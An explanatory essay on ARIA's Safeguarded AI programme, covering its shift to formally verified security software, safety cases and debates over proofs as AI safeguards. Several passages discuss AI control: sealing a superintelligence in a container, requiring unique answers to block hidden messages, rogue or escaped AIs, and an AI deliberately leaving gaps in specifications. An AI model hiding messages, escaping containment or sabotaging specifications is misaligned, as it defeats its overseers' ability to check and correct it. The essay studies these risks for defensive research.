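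The second cancellation came in 2026. The programme had funded small teams to study physical applications such as energy networks and supply chains, and ARIA had planned a second phase to use AI with guarantees in such settings. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main web page, announces the cancellation and attributes it to rapid progress, which had refuted the "hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI is AI that people can use for harm as well as good.

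This reason matters more to the original plan than the improvement in models' abilities does. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI to the public than a general-purpose chatbot. If anyone can use a powerful chatbot anyway, a safe alternative protects only those who choose it. An attacker could still use the chatbot, so even a correct guarantee could do little about the main danger.

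The small teams were allowed to finish. One of them, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. This is useful groundwork for a guarantee, but SAILS has not yet deployed a system that has one.

### Verified products in place of a verified AI

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple in April 2026, and he became a technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as normal for an agency whose directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension.

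Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, published in May, set out a new plan for the programme, which ends in late 2027. She wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become "less likely", so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient, which doesn't require rival powers to agree. Resilience here means that hospitals, power companies and other institutions can withstand attacks and accidents even if some people use AI recklessly.

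What the guarantee covers also changed. In the 2024 plan, people would deploy an AI controller along with a proof about its effects on the world. Under the new plan, AI agents mostly produce things such as programs, chip designs and scientific models, each with its own proof. Suppose AI agents write a firewall, a program that blocks unwanted network traffic, and prove that it never lets through a message that its rules forbid. A company installs only the firewall, so the guarantee doesn't require a theory of how the agents think. It covers every message anyone could send to that fixed program, and it lasts until someone changes the program or the machine it runs on.

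This guarantee is much easier to obtain, but it covers less. It excludes any AI that gives advice, negotiates or runs errands, because such an AI works by acting and leaves no finished product to check. Ammann still hopes to verify controllers for physical systems later, with a monitor and a backup as in the simplex architecture.

Most of the research money goes into tools for this kind of work. Researchers are designing a common language for combining different kinds of model, so that an epidemic model could feed into a model of electricity demand. Engineers are building a database that many AI agents can use at once and accepts a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof. Others are working on ways for people to review specifications, a task that Ammann thinks becomes more important as AI takes over the proofs.

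### Cybersecurity first

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a May call for proposals, offers £20 million to fund three to six "blue teams", which will build and verify security software, and one "red team", which will attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams work on software and proofs for six weeks, the red team attacks for one week, and the blue teams then study the results and choose their next target.

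ARIA chose this field partly because it thinks defenders can win there. An attacker who can only send data over a network has to find an input that makes a program do something its designers didn't intend. If a proof shows that the program always follows its specification, and the specification permits nothing harmful, then no input can make the program do harm. No comparable argument exists for biological attacks or manipulation, because nobody can list everything the target might do.

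One of the suggested targets is software that decides which devices may join a private network and what each may reach. The proof would show that only authorised devices can reach anything, and that this remains true as people add devices, change keys and withdraw permission. This property is an invariant, so the guarantee would have no end date. But the proof assumes that each device is correctly identified. If a swindler persuades the company to register his laptop as an employee's, the software will let him in even though the proof still holds.

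ARIA acknowledges such limits. It estimates that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide comes from what it calls "pure cyber", which excludes deception of staff, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical attacks. Even perfect proofs would therefore not prevent most of the total cost. A specification may also be incomplete, or an assumption may turn out false in use, so ARIA is paying for a red team. The red team can watch the blue teams' work throughout, but it has only one week per cycle to attack several systems, whereas the attackers in DARPA's trials had six weeks for each attempt. AI may partly make up for the shorter time.

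Ammann says the programme has not settled how quickly the methods will spread from security software to other fields, who will maintain the tools after 2027, or whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". Steerability matters even with a sound proof checker, because people will also rely on AI to help draft specifications and point out gaps in them, and no checker can detect a gap that an AI deliberately leaves out.

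### Results since May 2026

The new plan has produced few public results so far. ARIA intended the first security teams to start on 1 September 2026. In early December its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, still said they would be announced "in the coming months" and invited further applications, though the chosen teams may already be at work. A team that began in September could complete about eight cycles before the programme ends, while one that begins in January 2027 could complete five.

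The theoretical work is further along. ARIA's August project list, *Safeguarded AI*, includes 22 theory projects, seven closed and 15 active. Their main joint product will be a dissertation-length definition of the modelling language. Dalrymple expected it in September and hoped for usable tools by the end of 2027. He said the new proof database, Kolm, was at a very early stage.

ARIA warned in its call that AI systems searching for proofs would find any flaws in proof checkers, and it invited teams to verify the checkers themselves. The concern proved justified within weeks. In July, Lean's developers had to fix the checker flaw described earlier.

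### Dalrymple's change of mind

After the handover, Dalrymple said in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he still thinks the original plan is technically possible. Under that plan, people would keep a superintelligence in a sealed computer, give it precisely specified problems and accept only solutions that come with a proof. He thinks such a container could hold for at least 20 or 30 years.

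To prevent hidden messages, he would accept only provably unique answers, as Ammann had proposed. In his example, the AI designs a protective mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would qualify, so people add perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules, such as preferring the smoothest shape, until only one is left.

A commenter had once asked Ammann how much valuable work would fit this requirement. Dalrymple now guessed that such tasks generate 5 to 12% of gross domestic product (GDP), which he called a lot, but far less than unrestricted AI could offer. He gave no calculation or list of tasks, so the range is best treated as one expert's intuition.

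This guess can't be compared directly with the 5% threshold in the 2024 plan, because the two percentages measure different things. If unrestricted AI could do all of today's work and nothing more, tasks worth 5 to 12% of GDP would just meet the threshold. If it could also make the economy ten times larger, mostly through work without unique answers, the same tasks might fall well short.

Dalrymple's claim of feasibility also depends on things that don't exist yet. He said the strongest level of computer security needed for the container is still out of reach, though he expects it within a few years. The world model would be an explicit account of all scientific knowledge relevant to the problem, and he imagined thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing it with the help of AI. That may be possible in principle, but the programme hasn't tested it at anything near that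 scale.

He does think the plan is too late. When he first proposed it in 2022, he expected it to take five to ten years, so it would be ready between 2027 and 2032. He now believes it would have to be ready already to prevent anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence.

He also considers the global agreement unworkable. He cited a Reuters report from late 2025 about a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. He argued that China's leaders have reason to believe the project will succeed, whether or not it does, and so have less reason to accept a slowdown. He added that companies and governments would readily cooperate if they all believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more, but that they see a lower and falling risk. In the example of the two powers, this fall in perceived risk makes breaking the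 agreement worthwhile.

Dalrymple's own estimate of the risk has also fallen, from more than 70% in 2022 to under 5%. While he was still director, he put it at 5 to 8% in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue with an interviewer called Vals. He expected AI to turn out well because, he argued, models trained on human writing start with a fairly good understanding of what it means to be good, and further training guided by AI tends to improve it. He still called the remaining risk "unacceptable".

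He now expects many aligned AIs and some rogue ones. The aligned AIs would cooperate against the rogues, using verification tools to prove to one another that their software and plans are what they claim to be. This gives formal methods a new purpose but makes safety depend on most AIs being good, a dependence the gatekeeper was designed to avoid.

His evidence for this is hard to assess because much of it comes from his own long conversations with successive models, and he says he can't pass it on to others. Claude Fable 5, which wrote the podcast's introduction, noted there that a model that had only learned to imitate what people consider wise would give the same answers. It also warned listeners that Dalrymple's theory flatters it. His optimism may be correct, but it doesn't replace the bound on risk that he set out to obtain, and Ammann's plan still treats the reliability of future models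 as an open question.

### What the programme did and did not test

The cancellations, the handover and the new budget are documented. The claims that the gatekeeper could have worked, that it would have come too late and that governments would not have adopted it are judgements by people who know the programme well. These judgements deserve weight, particularly since Dalrymple had good reason to defend his own plan, but the programme tested only some of them.

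The programme tested technical feasibility least of all. ARIA stopped the machine-learning work before anyone had built a gatekeeper, so we still don't know whether the method works. If the blue teams produce software that survives every attack, they will add to the evidence for verified software from DARPA's trials and show whether AI can make such software much cheaper to produce, but they won't show that anyone can write an adequate world model of a power grid or a supply chain.

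The evidence about timing is stronger. Dalrymple's forecast for AI in general was too slow, though his forecast for the tools may still prove right. A five-year research programme has to produce guarantees for the AI that will exist when it ends, and ARIA had to change its plan within two years. Faster progress in AI also helps with the proofs, so it was sensible to move the money to tools that any future model can use. It helps much less with the slow work of getting people to agree on a specification or a grid operator to trust a new system.

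The people in charge lost hope of a timely political agreement. But neither Ammann nor Dalrymple points to a negotiation that failed, and there was no working demonstration of the gatekeeper to bring to one. Dalrymple thinks the United States and China could still agree to keep the most capable models away from the general public, because both could go on racing in every other respect. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to lead on global safeguards against losing control of AI, provided the United States and China join in.

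It's also impossible to tell from one programme which of the possible reasons made it change course. With ten times the money, or a start in 2018, the gatekeeper might have been ready before powerful chatbots were widespread, or it might still have stalled over the world model. Because ARIA changed the goals along the way, even complete success in 2027 won't answer the second objection in Dalrymple's plan. Somebody would still have to build the controller that ARIA cancelled, with a proven bound on harm and better performance than the uncertified systems it is meant to replace.

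## What a limited guarantee is worth

Nobody has built the gatekeeper that ARIA planned, and the theorems rule out a checker that is right about every system. Engineers can now obtain a proof about one program, controller or gate, which holds until something changes. Whether such proofs are worth the money and talent depends on how much danger they remove and what the same people could otherwise achieve.

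### Ending the search for the next flaw

When someone finds a prompt that makes an AI model misbehave, its developers usually train the model to handle that kind of prompt properly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this a game of cat and mouse, because developers need examples of an attack to train against it, and attackers keep finding new attacks. One crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

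Proofs can rule out some kinds of flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that would let an outsider take control. If its developers find and repair 95, an attacker who finds any of the other five can still get in. If they instead try to prove that no input gives an outsider control, they have to repair all 100, because the proof can't succeed until they do. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann adds that an AI that finds bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders, while verified software favours the defenders.

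But an attacker who can't use one route may try another. Suppose a gang can enter a company's network through a software flaw for £10,000 or by bribing an employee for £12,000. Removing every software flaw raises the gang's costs by only £2,000. If the bribe would cost £1 million, removing the flaws makes the attack 100 times as expensive. ARIA estimates that most of the cost of cyberattacks involves deception, bad configuration or other weaknesses outside "pure cyber", which suggests that attackers often have alternatives. In an accident, nobody is looking for another route, so a proof that rules out the cause of half of a factory's accidents prevents that half.

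### Assumptions that people can check

Proofs also require people to write down their assumptions, which Ammann considers an advantage. If the water tank's engineers forget to state how quickly the valve responds, they can't prove that the level stays below 12. An argument in ordinary language could reach the same conclusion without mentioning the valve, and readers might not notice the omission.

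Some AI companies train their models on written principles. Anyone can read these principles, but Ammann points out that it's unclear how they affect what the model does. Many companies also publish frameworks for managing the most serious risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, these frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power. A developer who wanted a proven bound would have to choose a number, and the public could then argue about whether a risk of, say, one in 10,000 was acceptable.

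Hatfield-Dodds's preferred list of dangers might provide much of this benefit with less effort. A written assumption also helps only if someone with the right knowledge reads it. An expert may question a stated limit on electricity demand without noticing that the specification omits the hospital. Auditing is therefore most reliable when the model is small and the auditors know the subject well.

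### Certificates for people who don't trust each other

Suppose two rival countries agree that neither will use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model, but neither will let the other's inspectors read its code. Ammann suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each country's chips could keep a signed count of their calculations, and the country could prove that the total was within the limit without revealing what it had trained. Safety tests are harder to use because a rival has little reason to believe the results without seeing sensitive details of the model.

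*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes hardware that could produce trustworthy reports about who is running what, and where. It presents this as an area where competing countries share an interest. Engineers still have to make such hardware efficient and install it in data centres.

The certificate covers only the chips that count their calculations. A country with a secret data centre could supply a valid proof about its declared chips and break the agreement elsewhere, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips. The number of calculations is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A certificate can show that a country is complying but doesn't give it a reason to comply, which is the problem that led ARIA to abandon its hopes for a timely agreement.

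### Using the same work again

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the term "safety tax" for what developers give up by choosing a safer method. The higher the tax, the more developers will refuse to use the method. In the paper's extreme example, a rule against building anything better than the AI of 2010 would be useless because too many developers would ignore it.

Ammann expects guarantees to become cheaper as people reuse them. A world model of a power grid describes power stations and transmission lines, so the grid's operators can keep it when they replace the AI. Suppose the world model and specification cost £20 million, and each new AI costs another £1 million to connect and check. The first guarantee costs £21 million, but ten cost £30 million, or £3 million each. Developers who rely on tests have to repeat many of them for every new AI.

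People who reuse a world model also reuse its mistakes. If 50 grid operators adopt a model that leaves out one kind of breakdown, one heatwave could cause all 50 grids to fail. The safety tax may also remain high for reasons that reuse can't change. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds predicts that ordinary software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. For those tasks, people will then keep using systems without guarantees, and somebody will have to manage the risks.

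### How a proof fits into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim depends on smaller claims, which can rest on different kinds of evidence. Suppose a hospital wants an AI to control the pumps that give patients morphine. The hospital will accept at most 10 dangerous overdoses per 100,000 treatments. Engineers place a small program between the AI and each pump to block any order above the patient's maximum dose.

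| Claim | Evidence | Most overdoses per 100,000 treatments if the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| The program never passes on an order above the maximum | Machine-checked proof | 0 |
| The pump delivers what the program orders | 100,000 test treatments without a failure | 3 |
| The maximum is safe for the patient | Clinical records | 2 |
| Staff enter the right patient's details | Hospital audits | 4 |

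The total is 9, so the system meets the requirement. The zero depends on the proof's assumptions, for example that the processor works. If the other three figures are 95% confidence bounds, we can be at least 85% confident that all three are correct.

Without the proof, the hospital would have to show by testing that the AI causes at most one overdose per 100,000 treatments. By the 3/*n* rule, that would take 300,000 test treatments without a failure, and the hospital would have to repeat the tests after every update to the AI. The proof makes these tests unnecessary, because the program blocks excessive doses whatever the AI orders. But the safety case covers only overdoses. An AI that gave too little morphine would leave patients in pain without exceeding the maximum, so the hospital would need other evidence that the AI gives enough.

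In *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Ammann and her co-author Ben Goldhaber, Goldhaber says the aim is to combine theory with testing in this way. Ammann compares it to the history of bridges, saying that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but engineers can now say that a particular bridge has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing if nobody overloads it. Bridge engineers can calculate how steel responds to a load, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how a large model responds to a new request.

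A safety case can also fail because nobody thought of a danger. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers a system trained through debates between AIs, with people judging parts of the argument. One of its main claims is that the system can't cause unacceptable outcomes if its error rate is no more than ε. To support this, developers must claim to have identified every relevant way the system could fail, using their own threat analysis and expert opinion as evidence. Proving a smaller ε would not make their list of failures more complete.

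Proofs can strengthen a safety case by failing for different reasons than other safeguards do. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* warns that a single weakness may defeat several safety techniques at once. Like the backup programs described earlier, two filters trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, while a proven maximum dose doesn't depend on training. Engineers could lose this advantage if they let one AI write both the specification and the tests, because it might leave the same gap in both.

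### What the same effort could achieve elsewhere

Hatfield-Dodds considers verification an important part of a portfolio but thinks its advocates promise too much. In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware" and described better software security as welcome but "not really an AI safety agenda". Another commenter replied that the approach was too new to be judged that way. AI agents have since proved security properties of more than 100 software libraries, so "vaporware" no longer describes verified software, though it still describes the gatekeeper for the physical world.

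Whether software security counts as AI safety depends on the danger. One commenter imagines a company that builds a powerful, well-behaved AI, only for thieves to steal a copy and use it to defeat the company's plans. In that case, the AI's good behaviour would not be enough without good security. But security does not protect against an owner who gives an AI harmful orders.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people will keep using AI only as a tool that answers well-defined questions. Anyone can ask the tool what a robot should do next, carry out the answer and ask again, which turns the tool into an agent. Omohundro replies that this is why society needs infrastructure that a powerful AI can't subvert. He concedes that regulating large data centres may not be enough, because even models that run on a phone may become powerful enough to do harm.

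Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 Singapore Consensus that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent AI incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but market incentives were not enough to make companies act. Paying for inspections and enforcement might therefore prevent more harm than paying for new proofs or tests. This objection is harder to answer than the charge of vaporware, because it holds even if the proofs succeed.

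The Consensus also warns against "safetywashing", which means justifying research by its safety benefits when it doesn't make AI safer overall. The warning is about methods for overseeing very capable AI, but the same concern applies to training AI to write proofs, because that training may also make a model better at mathematics and programming, and so better at helping to build more powerful models.

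### Whether guarantees will arrive in time

Dickson accepts that AI can help with proofs but expects modelling and specification to be harder. He argues that if people needed a superintelligence for that work, the guarantees would come too late to protect them from it. Ammann answers that less capable assistants would be enough. They could propose parts of a world model and look for cases it leaves out, while experts checked the result.

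Events so far support part of each view. Ammann pointed to a set of formal mathematics problems on which AI's success rate had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI has since solved much harder problems, and it now produces proofs faster than people can review the statements being proved. But specifications remain slow to write and easy to get wrong, as Dickson expected.

The deadline also depends on what the guarantee is for. A container for a superintelligence is useless if someone releases the superintelligence before the container is ready, but a verified firewall starts protecting a company the day it is installed, however quickly AI improves. Ammann calls for an "anytime" portfolio, which would offer the best protection available whenever the need arises. Limited guarantees suit this plan because engineers can finish and use them one at a time.

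### What people hear in the word "guarantee"

The 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* stated that formal verification "provides a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". A busy manager may overlook the assumptions and remember only the 100%. The 2026 edition leaves the sentence out of its discussion of verification. A commenter who works on Guaranteed Safe AI called "guaranteed" a misnomer, because the approach supplies only some of the layers of protection, and every layer has gaps.

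False confidence can cancel the benefit of a correct proof. Suppose a chemical plant has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, and a proof removes the causes of half that risk, lowering it to 1%. If the managers respond by cutting back on inspections and the remaining risk doubles, the plant is as dangerous as it was before.

The *International AI Safety Report* notes that people who supervise AI systems often trust them more than they should, but we can't infer from this how strongly a certificate would affect these supervisors. Stating the system, inputs, duration and assumptions on the certificate would help those who read it, but not buyers who see only the word "verified".

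### Dangers that nobody can model

Dickson also argues that if we can't prove that a drone will never hurt anyone, we should expect even less from proofs against AI escaping human control. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit every danger and excludes chatbots from it. Part of her answer is to protect the likely targets. A verified control system for a city's water supply can resist certain attacks whether they come from a criminal or an escaped AI, and its designers don't have to predict either attacker's goals.

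Verifying systems such as a water supply is a reasonable use of limited guarantees. The 2026 Singapore Consensus made resilience one of its four main areas of research because attempts to prevent harm have shown gaps. But verifying a water supply doesn't stop an AI from persuading the operators to misuse it. It also doesn't prevent slower harms, such as competition between AI systems gradually reducing people's influence over the economy.

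### Could safety measures make the final disaster worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Safety* that, under certain assumptions, safety measures are worse than none. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If we give it to her, she will fall from higher up and may die instead of breaking a few bones.

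Their argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a serious failure will happen, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The second is that the more powerful we expect AI to be at its first serious failure, the worse we should expect the outcome to be. The third is that safety measures delay that failure until AI is more powerful. The fourth is that we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

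Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, because safety has to be almost perfect and depends on fallible people and equipment, whereas causing damage requires no precision. Even if safety kept pace on average, one lapse at a late stage could be disastrous.

It might also be a mistake to look only at the first failure. In another of their examples, a terrorist plans to attack a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger but reduces the total number of deaths. Cappelen and colleagues agree that we should save the village, but they doubt that AI disasters would be as unconnected as these attacks, because a small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one.

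The argument depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose an early failure would do 10 units of harm and a late one 100. A safety measure that only delays the failure raises the expected harm from 10 to 100. If the measure instead has more than a 90% chance of preventing failure altogether, it lowers the expected harm below 10. In the comments under a forum post about the paper, one reader asks whether the argument just assumes its conclusion. Another objects that it overlooks pausing AI development, which would keep the potential harm from growing.

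Some limited guarantees are more like handles fixed to the rock than like chalk. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such handles could be a good idea, because they make a fall less likely and let the climber slow her fall. The proven maximum dose of morphine is like a handle because it limits the harm however capable the AI becomes. A certificate is more like chalk if it persuades people to give an AI more power without limiting what the AI can do with it.

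Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that preventing accidents might make a ban on advanced AI less likely, because accidents could build support for one. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object that it may be wrong to let people come to serious harm for such an uncertain benefit. A dangerous AI might also behave well until nobody can stop it, so there might be no warning. And preventing small accidents can teach people how to prevent large ones.

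Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want to make use of accidents that happen, not to cause or allow them. On that reading, their proposal gives no reason to withhold a guarantee. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, doubts that society is ready to learn much from accidents. It argues that when an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

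### What the expert assessments conclude

Two international assessments from 2026 treat proofs as a research topic rather than a dependable safeguard for today's most capable AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare, says that proofs about models depend on conditions in use matching those in testing. It adds that the methods don't scale to large models and are untested against many kinds of attacker. It reports "significant debate among experts" about their promise and says developers have made little use of them in released systems.

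The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists quantitative verification as a research priority. It says the methods could eventually support high confidence in some AI systems, but are neither common nor practical for the most advanced ones. Its examples include proofs about code that AI writes and about the software that contains an AI, which are closer to current practice than proofs about the AI itself. The contributors didn't all agree on how to rank the priorities, so the list doesn't show how much funding verification should get.

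These documents are not fully independent of the people who proposed Guaranteed Safe AI. Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and served on the steering committee of the Consensus with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. All three co-wrote the 2024 paper that named the approach. This overlap may help explain why the Consensus includes it, but both documents describe its limits plainly.

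### Comparing part of the risk with all of it

An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments affect a decision. Suppose AI failures cost a country's power companies an expected £1 billion a year. The companies can spend a fixed budget on better testing, which would reduce total losses by 10%, or on a guarantee for the control software, which causes 30% of the losses. The guarantee has a 50% chance of being ready in time. If it is, it will prevent only 90% of the losses it covers, because its assumptions will sometimes fail.

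Testing saves an expected £100 million a year. The guarantee saves 30% × 50% × 90% = 13.5% of the losses, or £135 million, so it is the better choice. But small changes to the example can reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Guarantee saves | Testing saves |
|---|---|---|
| None | £135 million | £100 million |
| The guarantee covers 20% of losses | £90 million | £100 million |
| Attackers find other routes and cause a third of the prevented losses | £90 million | £100 million |
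| A finished guarantee makes operators careless, and the losses it doesn't cover rise by 10% | £100 million | £100 million |
| The guarantee works for three years, but testing helps for only one | £405 million in total | £100 million in total |

People disagree most about the share of the risk that a guarantee can cover. With the other figures unchanged, the guarantee must cover more than about 22% of the losses to beat testing. Someone who thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from manipulation or loss of control might put the share at 5%, in which case even a perfect guarantee would save only £50 million.

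Experts also disagree about the value of the alternative. Hatfield-Dodds expects more from studying threats directly, while the *International AI Safety Report* describes slow progress on making models reliable in the worst case. If testing reduced losses by only 5%, the guarantee would need to cover just over 11% of all losses to be the better choice.

The calculation can therefore favour proof for one system and testing for another. If flaws in a firewall's code cause 80% of the losses from attacks on it, a guarantee with the same chances of success would prevent 36% of those losses. Testing would have to become more than three times as effective to match that. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the share of losses that a guarantee could cover may be close to zero, so almost any improvement in testing would be worth more.
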